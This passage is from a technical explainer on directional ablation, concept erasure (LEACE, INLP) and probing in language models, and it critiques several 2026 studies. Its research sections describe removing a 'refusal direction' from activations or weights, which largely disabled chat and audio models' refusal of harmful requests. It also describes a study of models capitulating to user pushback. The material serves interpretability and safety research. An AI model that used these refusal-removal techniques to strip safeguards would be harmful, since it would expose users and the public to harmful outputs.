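Double ablation reflects an activation across the plane perpendicular to the direction, turning $(4,5,1)$ into $(-3.68,-5.24,1)$. The activation keeps its length, and its component along the direction changes sign but not size. This removes no information about the behaviour, because the reflection can be undone. Both groups now lie at negative values, far from the range of 2.6 to 9.2 that the original examples covered, so they have not simply traded places.

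Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, used double ablation because single ablation had not worked. They studied whether language models confuse moral goodness with other kinds of value, such as good grammar or a high price. They extracted a morality direction from 48 sentences about good deeds and 48 about bad ones, and ablated it at every token, one layer at a time, while the model rated sentences.

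Before testing the effect of ablation on grammar and prices, the researchers checked whether it disturbed the model's moral ratings. Single ablation did not do so reliably, but double ablation did. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, double ablation lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did not change.

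Cho and colleagues are not certain why single ablation failed, but suggest that the model may represent morality strongly or redundantly. Redundancy would explain the pattern, as in the OR gate: deleting one of several redundant signals changes little, whereas reversing it makes it conflict with the others. Later layers may also have restored the deleted part, since each run edited only one layer. By the usual test, though, the failed check is evidence that the direction is not necessary, at least at any single layer.

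Double ablation of the morality direction also made the model's price ratings more accurate, raising their correlation with real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Cho and colleagues conclude that removing moral information reduced its interference with other judgements. But double ablation reverses the moral signal rather than removing it, and a reversed signal at one layer could cancel moral influences that reach the rating by other routes. The experiment therefore shows that the direction affects price ratings, which was their main question, but not what the ratings would be without it.

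### What each choice of site can show

The formula changes one activation, so a researcher also has to decide where to apply it. A model with 32 layers that processes 100 tokens has 3,200 activations, counting one per layer for each token.

Suppose the researcher ablates the direction at layer 16 only. The activation's dot product with the direction falls from 6.4 to 0 there. But if the MLP block in layer 17 then adds a vector whose dot product with the direction is 3, the activation's dot product rises to 3. The information layer 17 uses to do this may remain in other parts of the same activation that are correlated with what the direction carried. If the researcher edited only the last token, attention heads can also copy the information from earlier tokens.

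*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes both routes in a mathematical analysis of training, during which the learning signal pushes the network to rebuild what an ablation removes. A typical ablation experiment doesn't update the weights, so the model is under no such pressure. But the routes still exist, and a trained model may already contain components that use them.

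Marshall and colleagues edited every token at the chosen layer so that no information could flow around the edit through other tokens. Whatever the earlier layers compute has to pass through these activations to reach the later ones, though information can still get through in the components orthogonal to the direction. Editing every token can also delete other information, because researchers usually fit the direction at a single position and it may carry something else at other tokens.

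Ablating a direction at every layer prevents later layers from restoring it. Arditi and colleagues ablate twice per layer, before the attention block and before the MLP block, to remove whatever one block writes along the direction before the next block reads it. Removing a single direction this way at all tokens largely disabled the refusal of harmful requests in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Jalal-Kamali likewise took a direction from layer 40 of a Llama model and removed it at all 80 layers so that later layers could not rewrite it. The model then asked clarifying questions less than half as often, while removing a random direction changed nothing.

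All-layer ablation is the stronger test of whether a model needs a direction, but it cannot show which of the 80 removals mattered. It also relies on the direction meaning the same thing at every layer. A direction from layer 40 may overlap with something different at layer 5, which the ablation would also delete. The behaviour could then change because of damage at a layer that has little to do with it. A fair comparison therefore requires deleting the random direction at every layer too.

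Ablating the direction at one layer per run, for each layer in turn, gives a profile of where the model depends on it. In the simplest case, only two components are involved: one in layer 14 that writes the direction and one in layer 20 that reads it. Ablation before layer 14 has no effect because the direction has not been written yet, and ablation after layer 20 has no effect because the model has already used it. Ablation between the two removes the information before layer 20 can read it. The layer where ablation has the largest effect therefore need not be the layer that computed the information. If a component in layer 17 can write the direction again, ablation at layer 15 will show no effect, even though the direction is present there and the model uses it later.

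### Refusal in an audio model, layer by layer

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, used a profile of this kind to find where refusal depends on a direction in models that accept speech. Such a model joins an audio encoder to a text model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests. When the model refuses a spoken request, the direction responsible could be in either part.

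They used synthetic speech for 588 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request from the same domain. For each layer they tested, they computed a separate mean difference at the last position of the prompt. They then ablated this direction at every token in that layer only, and rescaled each activation to its original length.

They measured the effect with a refusal margin, which compares the model's scores for first words typical of refusals, such as "Sorry", with those for words typical of compliance, such as "Sure". Their main model was Qwen2.5-Omni, which contains a text model with 28 layers. Its margin averaged 6.85 on harmful requests from four categories that they had not used to fit the directions.

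| Site of the ablation | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Projector, where audio enters the text model | −0.013 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |
| Layers 8 to 15 together | −6.01 |

Random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02 at any single site. The effect of the fitted directions starts to grow at layer 14, is largest from layers 15 to 18, and is still about half its maximum at layer 26. At layer 16, ablation reduced the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25, which slightly favours compliance. In the four other models that Foo and Lee tested, the largest effects also came from the middle and late layers of the text model.

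During spoken requests, ablating a direction fitted on the text model using only written requests had 99% of the effect of ablating the audio-fitted direction. Transfer from audio to text was weaker, at 73%. Both results suggest that the combined model inherits much of its refusal direction from the text model.

The audio part matters despite the −0.013 result. When Foo and Lee set the encoder's entire output to zero, the margin fell by 4.7. A spoken request can reach the text model only through the audio part, but no single direction they tested there carries what matters for refusal. Deleting 16 directions together at the projector changed the margin by only 0.14. Removing a direction inside the encoder also had no effect, but they rightly discount this result because only 2 to 3% of the removed part would have survived the encoder's last processing steps.

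The effect sizes in the table also depend on the contrast set. The harmless requests came from templates and the harmful ones did not, so the directions partly reflect that difference in phrasing. When Foo and Lee refitted the direction with naturally phrased harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. It was still stronger than the effect at layer 8, which was −0.03.

Harmful and harmless requests already separate almost perfectly along the layer 8 direction, with an AUROC of at least 0.997, yet ablating it there has about one seventieth of the effect of ablating at layer 16. Either the model does not use the direction at layer 8, or later layers restore it. To investigate, Foo and Lee ablated each layer's own direction at layers 8 to 15 together, and the margin fell by 6.01.

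This result is some evidence for restoration, since layers that seem dispensable one at a time appear to have an effect together. But the range includes layer 15, where ablation has a large effect by itself, and Foo and Lee acknowledge that the test does not settle the question. Stopping at layer 13 would have been more informative, because ablating any single layer up to that point has little effect.

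They also tested whether putting the removed amount back would restore refusal, which they call scalar rescue. For each prompt, they recorded the dot product with the layer-16 direction at the last position. They then ablated the direction and added it back at every token, multiplied by that one number. In the four-point example, the number for $(4,5,1)$ is 6.4, and adding $6.4\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ to the ablated $(0.16,-0.12,1)$ restores the original. If $G$ is the refusal margin, the recovery is

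$$\frac{G_{\text{rescued}} - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{ablated}}},$$

which is 0 if the rescue does nothing and 1 if it restores the whole margin. The average recovery was 0.950, against 0.000 for a random coordinate.

Some of this success follows from the setup, because the rescue almost exactly undoes the ablation at the last position. The other tokens are more informative. They get the last token's amount along the direction instead of their own, and the margin still recovers, so their own amounts seem to matter little.

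The rescue restores an amount that is both typical of harmful requests and within the normal range, so it does not show which of these the margin depends on. Setting the amount to the average for harmless requests, instead of zero, would help to separate the two. If the margin recovered under that edit, the original drop would have come more from zero being an unusual value than from the loss of the harmful signal.

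### The most readable layer and the most sensitive layer

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) compared readability and sensitivity to ablation across all the layers of several small models, on tasks with definite right answers. Layer 8 of the audio model was easy to read from but hardly sensitive to ablation. In the main task, the model reads a string of brackets and reports the nesting depth, or number of brackets still open, at each position.

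At each layer, Jiang trained a probe to read the depth, ablated the probe's direction at that layer alone, and measured the loss of accuracy. Losses are percentages of the gap between the unedited model's accuracy and chance, so a loss of 100% would put the model at chance. These directions come from probes rather than mean differences, but both require the same choice of layer.

| Model (number of layers) | Layer where the probe is most accurate | Loss from ablation there | Layer where ablation costs most | Loss from ablation there |
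|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (12) | 11 | 18.6 | 7 | 30.2 |
| Pythia-410M (24) | 22 | 3.8 | 9 | 21.2 |
| Mamba-130M (24) | 23 | 0.7 | 19 | 46.3 |

Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 11 is the last layer of Pythia-160M. Ablating a random direction at layer 7 of this model caused a drop of 0.4 points, compared with 30.2 for the probe's direction. Mamba is a recurrent architecture without attention. In all three models, ablation causes the largest drop at an earlier layer than the one where the probe is most accurate.

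The evidence from Pythia-160M is weaker than that from Mamba. Its loss of 30.2 is an average over four training runs with a standard deviation of 19.0, so it is hard to distinguish from the 18.6 at layer 11. In the caption to a plot of the same experiment, Jiang describes the loss at the last layer as near zero, which is also inconsistent with the 18.6. The probe was at or near its maximum accuracy from layer 6 onwards, so layer 11 was the best by only a small margin. In Mamba, the loss falls from 46.3 at layer 19 to 0.7 at layer 23 while the probe becomes more accurate, and this drop is much too large to be explained by variation between runs.

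The pattern does not hold for every task. When Pythia-160M was tested on whether the number of ones so far in a string was odd or even, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, and ablation also reduced performance most at that layer. The drop was only 3.6 points, with a standard deviation of 6.4.

Mamba's late layers may be insensitive because they spread the bracket depth over many directions. As with the audio encoder, the model still depends on the activations there, even though deleting one direction has little effect. When Jiang took the whole activation at layer 22 from one string and put it into the run on another, at the position where the model had to answer, this recovered 98% of the difference in the score for the first string's answer.

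Choosing a layer by probe accuracy can create apparent differences between models. In a four-layer Mamba that Jiang trained on the bracket task, several layers reached perfect probe accuracy, so the choice among them was random. Layer 2 was chosen in two training runs and layer 3 in the other two. Ablation reduced performance by 12 to 14% at layer 2 and had no effect at layer 3, so averaging the results would have made the runs appear to disagree. Jiang avoids this by taking the earliest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best.

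Even "the same layer" can refer to different vectors. For Pythia, a widely used software library returns the last layer's activations after a final normalisation step, but an ablation usually edits them before that step. For Mamba, the stored residual stream leaves out the current block's output. If the probe reads one of these vectors and the ablation edits the other, the direction no longer matches the activation it is supposed to change. Jiang traced an earlier finding, that pretrained Mamba has no sensitive layer, to a mismatch of this kind. The loss of 46.3 at layer 19 appeared once the probe and the ablation used the same vector.

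Jiang treats all these losses as measures of how fragile a layer is when it loses one direction. They do not show whether the model needs the bracket depth at that layer, because the rest of the activation may still contain it.

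## Whether the removal erases the information

Jiang uses a refit test to check whether activations still contain a property after ablation. The test ablates the first probe's direction and then trains a new probe on the ablated activations at the same layer. If the ablation had removed the property, the new probe would do badly. In a four-layer Transformer that outputs bracket depth, the probe at the first layer had an accuracy of 1.000 before the ablation, and the new probe had the same accuracy after it. In a Mamba that outputs parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd or even), accuracy at the last layer went from 0.987 to 0.988.

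Jiang ran the test on 15 combinations of task and architecture, with four training runs each. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's. Both exceptions were Mamba runs on parity, and accuracy changed much in only one of them. A probe for a property with more than two values uses several directions, and a new probe's accuracy still recovered after Jiang deleted all of them at once.

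Jiang concludes that ablating one probe direction cannot show whether a model needs a property, whatever happens to its performance. The bracket Transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy, but the depth was as readable as before, so missing depth information cannot explain the loss. When performance does not drop, the model may still be reading the property from what the ablation left.

### Two copies of one property

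Jiang explains this with an activation of only two numbers. Both store the same yes-or-no property $y$, which is 1 or 0, so $\mathbf{h} = (y, y)$. Suppose the probe reads only the first number, which makes its direction $(1,0)$. Ablating that direction gives

$$(y,y) - y\,(1,0) = (0,y).$$

After the removal, the old probe can no longer recover $y$, but a new one can recover it from the second number. Performance collapses if the model's later layers use the first number and stays the same if they use the second, but the new probe succeeds in both cases.

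The difference-of-means direction gives another result. The two groups average $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, so the unit direction is $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the activation's dot product with it is $\sqrt{2}\,y$. Ablating it gives

$$(y,y) - \sqrt{2}\,y\,\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0,0),$$

which leaves nothing for a new probe or for the model to read.

The example does not explain why a probe would use only one of two identical copies. Jiang's probes penalise large weights, which favours spreading the weight equally, and equal weights would give the mean-difference direction. But Jiang also standardises the activations, dividing each number by its standard deviation before training and dividing the probe's weights by the same amount afterwards. Suppose one copy is larger, as in $\mathbf{h} = (y, 3y)$. The standardised copies are identical and get equal weights, so the final division gives the first number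 three times the weight of the second. The probe's direction is therefore $(3,1)/\sqrt{10}$, while the mean-difference direction is $(1,3)/\sqrt{10}$. Ablating the probe's direction leaves $(-0.8y, 2.4y)$, from which $y can still be recovered exactly, while ablating the mean-difference direction leaves nothing. Jiang warns that dividing the weights in this way favours numbers that barely vary.

### What equal averages guarantee

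Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove the general result in *LEACE*. A linear predictor outputs $b + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ for an activation $\mathbf{x}$, and a loss measures how wrong the output is. No linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess if and only if the two groups have the same average activation. The theorem covers every convex loss, including the logistic loss that most probes minimise.

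One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Within each group, the average loss is therefore at least the loss at the average output. Because the predictor is linear, its average output is $b + \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}$, where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the group's average activation. If both groups have the same $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, their average outputs are also the same, and always guessing that value does at least as well as the predictor.

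For the other half, start from the best constant guess under the logistic loss and ask whether small weights would improve it. If $p$ is the share of examples with the behaviour, the gradient of the loss $L$ at $\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{0}$ is

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{w}} L = -p(1-p)\,(\boldsymbol{\mu}^+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}^-).$$

If the means differ, a small step along their difference lowers the loss, so a constant guess can be the best only if the means are equal.

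Directional ablation with a mean-difference direction makes the two averages equal, so it meets the condition. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed this operation as Mean Projection. Adding the same reference value back to every activation keeps the averages equal. Ablating at half or double strength leaves them unequal, so a new probe could still detect the property.

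Belrose and colleagues also derive LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), the edit that makes the averages equal with the smallest average squared change to the activations. For two groups, LEACE moves each activation along the mean difference, and the covariance-corrected direction determines how far. In the four-point example, it moves the two examples with the behaviour 2.5 units one way and the other two 2.5 units the other way. Ordinary ablation moves the four activations by between 2.6 and 9.2 units.

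### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem is about loss, and a linear rule can have good accuracy even when no linear rule has a good loss. After ablation in the four-point example, the examples with the behaviour lie at 0.2 and 0.6 along the direction $(0.8,-0.6,0)$, and those without it lie at −1 and 1.8. Both groups average 0.4, but a rule that labels everything below −0.5 as "without" and everything else as "with" gets three of the four right, while a constant guess gets two.

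Outliers can make the gap much larger. Suppose 100 examples without the behaviour all have the value 0, while 99 examples with it have the value 1 and one has the value −99. Both groups average 0, so the theorem applies, but a threshold at 0.5 sorts 199 of the 200 correctly. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) points out that if the averages are only nearly equal, accuracy can even be perfect while the loss stays arbitrarily close to that of a constant guess. Haghighatkhah and colleagues acknowledge the weakness to outliers and propose replacing the averages with a kind of multidimensional median, which takes a lot of computation.

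In their experiments, the averages worked well. After they deleted one mean-difference direction from the word vectors for 7,500 words associated with men and 7,500 associated with women, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell to 50.6%, about chance. A small neural network still reached 81.6%, because the theorem does not limit nonlinear classifiers. In the four-point example, a nonlinear classifier could get all four examples right by checking whether the value is more than one unit from 0.4. Most of a language model's components compute nonlinear functions, so they may still be able to use information that no linear probe can find.

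The averages are also equal only on the examples that the researcher used to fit the direction. For example, the direction that Jalal-Kamali fitted on half of the requests had an estimated cosine of 0.91 with the one that unlimited data would give. If that estimate is right, ablating the direction would leave about 42% of the true mean difference on new requests, and a new probe with enough data could find that remainder.

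Even equal averages over a whole dataset can hide differences within parts of it. Suppose that hard questions make up 70% of flips and 30% of holds. If flips and holds had the same average among hard questions, and also among easy ones, their overall averages would differ by

$$(0.7 - 0.3)\,(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{hard}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{easy}}).$$

An ablation that equalises the overall averages must therefore either also remove the mean difference between hard and easy questions or leave flips and holds distinguishable among questions of similar difficulty. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict arises for any two associated properties. They tested it on image models' representations of chest X-rays, where having a chest tube is strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. After LEACE had equalised the averages for patients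 with and without a tube, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

Erasing a property with more than two values can require removing several directions, because the averages of $k$ groups can differ in up to $k-1$ independent directions. For example, a bracket depth that runs from 0 to 10 has 11 values, so erasing it can take ten directions, even when the researcher computes them from group averages.

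Finally, the guarantee holds only at one layer and for the kind of token the researcher averaged over. Later layers may rebuild the property from nonlinear traces or from other tokens. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed part-of-speech information from single layers of BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, and trained new probes on the layers above. Their accuracy was only 6 to 13 points below normal after a removal at any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points below after a removal at a higher layer. The surrounding words are strong clues to a token's part of speech, and the layers above could have used them to rebuild it.

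Editing one layer changes the activations at the next, so directions fitted on the unedited model may no longer match them. To remove the property at every layer, Belrose and colleagues therefore fit LEACE to the first layer, apply it, run the model on to the second layer, fit again, and continue through the last layer.

### Iterative nullspace projection

If the researcher uses probe directions instead of averages, one direction is rarely enough, but it is possible to continue until nothing readable remains. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call this iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It has four steps:

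1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete the classifier's direction, or directions, from every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left.
4. Repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common value.

In the two-copy example, the first round deletes $(1,0)$ and the second deletes $(0,1)$, which leaves $(0,0)$. Each new classifier is trained on data with nothing left along the earlier directions, so all the directions are at right angles to one another. The researcher can therefore delete them together as one subspace.

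Ravfogel and colleagues used support vector machines, which are linear classifiers that separate two groups by the widest possible gap. The boundary depends mainly on the examples nearest the gap, so it can miss a difference between the groups as a whole. On the gendered word vectors, INLP took 14 rounds to reduce a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.5%, while removing one mean difference had reduced it to 50.6%. After 35 rounds of INLP, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

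Deleting more directions than necessary makes the effect on behaviour hard to interpret. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared the methods on BERT, which has 768 numbers per activation. They removed grammatical information from the last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Its accuracy was 94.12% before any removal, because the word was visible in the input. For mean projection, they deleted one direction per grammatical class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average of all the others.

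| Information removed | Method | Directions deleted | Word accuracy (%) | Accuracy after deleting as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | INLP | 779 | 8.74 | 4.67 |
| Syntactic role | Averages | 41 | 79.49 | 93.98 |
| Part of speech, fine | INLP | 765 | 14.60 | 4.86 |
| Part of speech, fine | Averages | 45 | 65.39 | 93.85 |
| Part of speech, coarse | INLP | 240 | 72.95 | 90.21 |
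| Part of speech, coarse | Averages | 12 | 86.87 | 94.05 |

For syntactic role and fine part of speech, INLP deleted about as many directions as the activation has dimensions, and deleting random directions did even more damage, so we can't tell from those results whether BERT uses the information. Both INLP and the method based on averages brought new probes close to the accuracy of guessing the most common class, but only the method based on averages consistently did more damage than deleting random directions.

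### What deleting a whole subspace costs the model

Jiang uses INLP, with logistic probes, instead of single-direction ablation. If a model fails after INLP removes every linear trace of a property, but deleting the same number of random directions does little, then the model needed what INLP removed. Besides parity and bracket depth, Jiang used a permutation task, in which the model tracks the order of three objects through swaps and rotations. The main experiments used five small architectures with 128 numbers per activation, and removed at most 100 directions, even if a probe still worked. For the pretrained models, which have 768 numbers per activation, the limit was 256. Losses are again fractions of the gap between normal accuracy and chance.

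| Task and models | Directions deleted | Loss, INLP subspace | Loss, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity and permutation, nine of ten combinations | 66 to 100 | 0.78 to 0.98 | 0.000 to 0.039 |
| Parity, small Mamba | 72 | 0.46 | 0.000 |
| Bracket depth, all five small architectures | 100 | 0.70 to 0.93 | 0.31 to 0.64 |
| Bracket depth, same models | 32 | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.01 to 0.28 |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
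| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 | 0.89 | 0.013 |
| Bracket depth, Pythia-160M | 256 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Bracket depth, Mamba-130M | 256 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

On parity and permutations, ablating a single probe direction reduced these small models' performance by only 0 to 5%. That result alone would have suggested that they hardly used the property at these layers. Deleting the subspace eliminated nearly all of the performance in most of them. The contrast may be less sharp than these results suggest, because elsewhere in the paper, in a comparison with energy-matched random directions, Jiang reports single-direction losses on parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the Transformer.

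The bracket results are harder to interpret because deleting 100 of 128 dimensions leaves little of the activation, and deleting random subspaces of that size was also destructive. Jiang therefore also compares the models with only 32 directions deleted. Deleting random subspaces of this size lowered the scores of the Transformer and the two Mamba variants by less than 0.04, but it lowered those of the two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, by 0.28 and 0.14.

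Most of these erasures were also incomplete. In seven of the ten combinations for parity and permutations, at least one run reached the limit before a new probe fell to chance. In the LSTM trained on parity, a new probe was still 86% accurate after 100 deletions, while the model had lost 0.97 of its performance. This loss shows that the model depended on those particular directions, since deleting random ones caused no loss. But by Jiang's own argument, it cannot show that the model needed the property, because the property was still readable. In the pretrained models, the new probe reached chance in only 4 of 16 runs, and Jiang treats the losses there as lower bounds on the loss from a complete erasure.

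The low average for the small Mamba on parity includes one run in which the erasure was complete but performance did not drop. INLP finished after 23 directions, a new probe scored 0.514 against a chance level of 0.5, and the model still solved the task. This is the only such case among the small models, but it shows that a model can do without linearly readable information at a layer. The result is odd because this was the last layer, so little computation remained to recover the answer. The model's output step may have used an accurate rule that a probe trained to minimise loss would miss, as in the outlier example, or a final normalisation may have made parity linearly readable again. Jiang compared linear with nonlinear probes, but on intact activations, so we cannot tell from that comparison whether a nonlinear copy survived the erasure.

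### How far the objection reaches

Jiang's refit results are for logistic probe directions and do not carry over directly to differences of means. The refusal experiments of Arditi and colleagues, Foo and Lee's work on audio models and Jalal-Kamali's study all ablated differences of means between two groups. The earlier capitulation study that Aamir and Bin Adil followed up also fitted a difference of means, but the direction failed its validation test in both small models. After a difference of means is ablated, a new probe must fail on the activations used for the fit, provided that the ablation changes nothing else there. A refit test on the same data will therefore always look reassuring. For LEACE, He and colleagues likewise point out that a probe at chance on the fitting data provides no evidence about new data. An informative test would use new examples and also train probes at other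 token positions and in later layers.

The guarantee also fails for some common variations. Arditi and colleagues take a direction from one layer and delete it at every layer, which may not equalise the averages at the other layers. It may not equalise them at the original layer either, because the edits at earlier layers change the activations there. Foo and Lee ablate at one layer but then restore each activation's original length, which multiplies each activation by a different factor. In the four-point example, this would move the two averages 5.2 units apart in a new direction, because the examples with the behaviour had longer activations to begin with. The effect should be far smaller in real activations, where one direction usually accounts for little of the length, but ruling it out requires refitting a probe.

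The objection weakens claims about the property more than claims about the direction. In the two-copy example, if the model reads the first number, it depends on $(1,0)$, even though ablating that direction erases no information. A large drop that random directions do not reproduce is still evidence that the model uses the direction. It does not show that the model needs the property, because the same activation may contain another, unused copy. If the direction came from a probe, seeing no drop is weak evidence that the model does not use the property. The evidence is somewhat stronger if the direction is a mean difference, because a model that used the property would then have had to rely on another token, a nonlinear trace or a later reconstruction.

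Information about a different property can survive the removal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) removed a refusal direction, the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests, from the output weights of one layer in each of three chat models. New probes for moral content remained perfectly accurate in all three. In one model, refusals fell from 25% to zero on a set of borderline and harmful requests, while its moral judgements hardly changed. This is consistent with the theorem, because the researchers fitted the direction to harmfulness but probed for moral content. It suggests that the models do not need most of what they represent about morality to refuse. The edit may not have erased information about harmfulness either, since it stops one layer from writing along the direction but leaves what earlier layers wrote.

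Even an ablation that erases the property can exaggerate how much the model relied on it, by removing other information too. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 13B and measured the model's prediction error in bits per byte of text. The error rose from 0.66 to 1.84 with LEACE, and to 3.26 with an older method that also equalises the averages but, like directional ablation, deletes the directions outright. Both methods removed the same linear information about part of speech, so the older method's additional error came from removing other information. A comparison with random directions would not have revealed this, because removing random subspaces of the same size left the error at 0.66.

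## Measuring whether the behaviour changed

After deleting a direction, a researcher has to decide whether the model behaves differently, and how they count the behaviour can matter as much as the deletion. The capitulation study by Aamir and Bin Adil is a good case to follow in full because they fixed their hypotheses and pass marks before collecting data and reported a prediction that turned out wrong.

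### Eight models and 568 questions

The study used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. The 568 questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. Each model first answered every question once, and only the questions it got right were used in its main experiment. In that experiment, the model answered each question again, received a line of pushback and gave a second reply. The four types of pushback were plain doubt, a claim of expertise, distress, and an appeal to what other people think. Each type had five wordings, so that no result would depend on a single sentence. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, identified the final answer in each reply.

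The researchers recorded activations at the last token before the second reply. For each question that had produced both flips and holds, they computed the difference between the mean activations for the two outcomes, then averaged these differences over questions. Each model had between 17 and 84 questions with both outcomes.

A direction can, by luck, separate the examples it was computed from. In an earlier study, *No Usable "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026), which used 52 exchanges about 13 questions, a direction separated exchanges where the model flipped from those where it held with an AUROC of 0.81. On questions left out of the fit, the AUROC was 0.53, about chance.

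The newer study therefore used leave-one-question-out scoring. It computed the direction without the exchanges about one question, scored those exchanges, and repeated this for every question. It left out whole questions because exchanges about the same question share most of their text.

A direction passed if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and exceeded a threshold computed from shuffled labels. The threshold was the mean AUROC plus two standard deviations over 20 reruns of the whole procedure, each with the flip and hold labels shuffled within each question. Twenty shuffles give only a rough threshold. By the formula Jiang uses for random baselines, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, with 20 shuffles and about 0.002 with 500.

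| Model | Questions with both outcomes | AUROC | Shuffled-label threshold | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | no |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | no |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | yes |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | no |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | no |
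| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | yes |

As a positive control, the same procedure separated prompts with pushback from prompts without it, with an AUROC of 1.000 in all eight models. The procedure can therefore find an obvious direction, but it might still miss a faint one.

The scores may partly reflect the type of pushback, and neither pass mark rules this out. Each question was tested once with each type, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different types. Qwen-7B flipped under plain doubt but not under distress on 49 questions, and did the reverse on only 15. A direction that recorded only the type of pushback would therefore predict flips better than chance, even on new questions. Shuffling the labels also destroys this pattern, so the threshold doesn't exclude such a direction. Aamir and Bin Adil acknowledge the problem and computed a separate direction within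 each type of pushback. These directions all had positive cosines with one another, but in Qwen-7B the cosines ranged from 0.10 to 0.50, which is fairly loose agreement.

### Three ablations

They then ablated the direction at every layer in three models, testing on questions they had not used to fit it. Because ablation can change the first answer, they compared only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without ablation. This makes the flip rates comparable, but it excludes every question on which ablation made the first answer wrong, so the flip rate does not measure that damage.

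| Model | AUROC | Questions | Flip rate before ablation | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (fails) | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 [−5.9, +2.1] |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (passes) | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 [−8.3, −1.2] |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (passes) | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 [−2.0, +4.8] |

In Qwen-7B, ablation reduced the flip rate from 17.8% to 13.0%, a drop of roughly a quarter. Each question had four exchanges, for 600 in total, so the number of flips fell from about 107 to 78.

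Aamir and Bin Adil infer that how far a direction scores above the 0.70 threshold predicts whether removing it will change behaviour. This hypothesis is reasonable, but three models give it only weak support. If score and effect were unrelated, the direction with the best score would still have the largest effect one time in three. The other two directions are also in the wrong order, since flips fell slightly for the one that failed and rose slightly for the one that barely passed.

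The inference also assumes that Qwen-7B's effect is real and Qwen-1.5B's is absent, because only the first interval excludes zero. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, calls this the overlap fallacy, because it mistakes a difference in statistical power for a difference in kind. It is better to compare the two effects directly. The interval widths imply standard errors of about 1.8 points for Qwen-7B and 2.0 for Qwen-1.5B. The effects differ by 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from about −8 to +3, so the data don't show that the rejected direction matters less. Qwen-7B and Llama-8B do differ, by 6.2 points with an interval from about −11 to −1, but they come from different model families, so the difference may have nothing to do with the directions' scores.

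There is also no strong reason to expect AUROC alone to predict the size of an effect. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Two directions can have the same AUROC even if flips and holds lie much further apart along one of them, and ablating that direction removes a larger difference.

Testing Qwen-14B, which passed with 0.720, would add a fourth data point. Aamir and Bin Adil predict no effect there, but they postponed the test to save money. A null result would be weak evidence, because a 27% reduction from that model's flip rate of 15.1% would be 4.1 percentage points, and a test as precise as the one on Qwen-7B would need an effect of about 5 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

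The ablation in Qwen-1.5B was also the negative control for general disturbance. Its interval extends to −5.9, which includes an effect as large as Qwen-7B's. That limit is 25% of the original flip rate, close to the 27% in Qwen-7B. The control is therefore too imprecise to rule out a general disturbance even in the smaller model. Aamir and Bin Adil did not ablate a random direction in any model, so their result shows that removing this direction reduces flips in Qwen-7B, but not that the effect is specific to this direction.

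### Wrong answers and withdrawn answers

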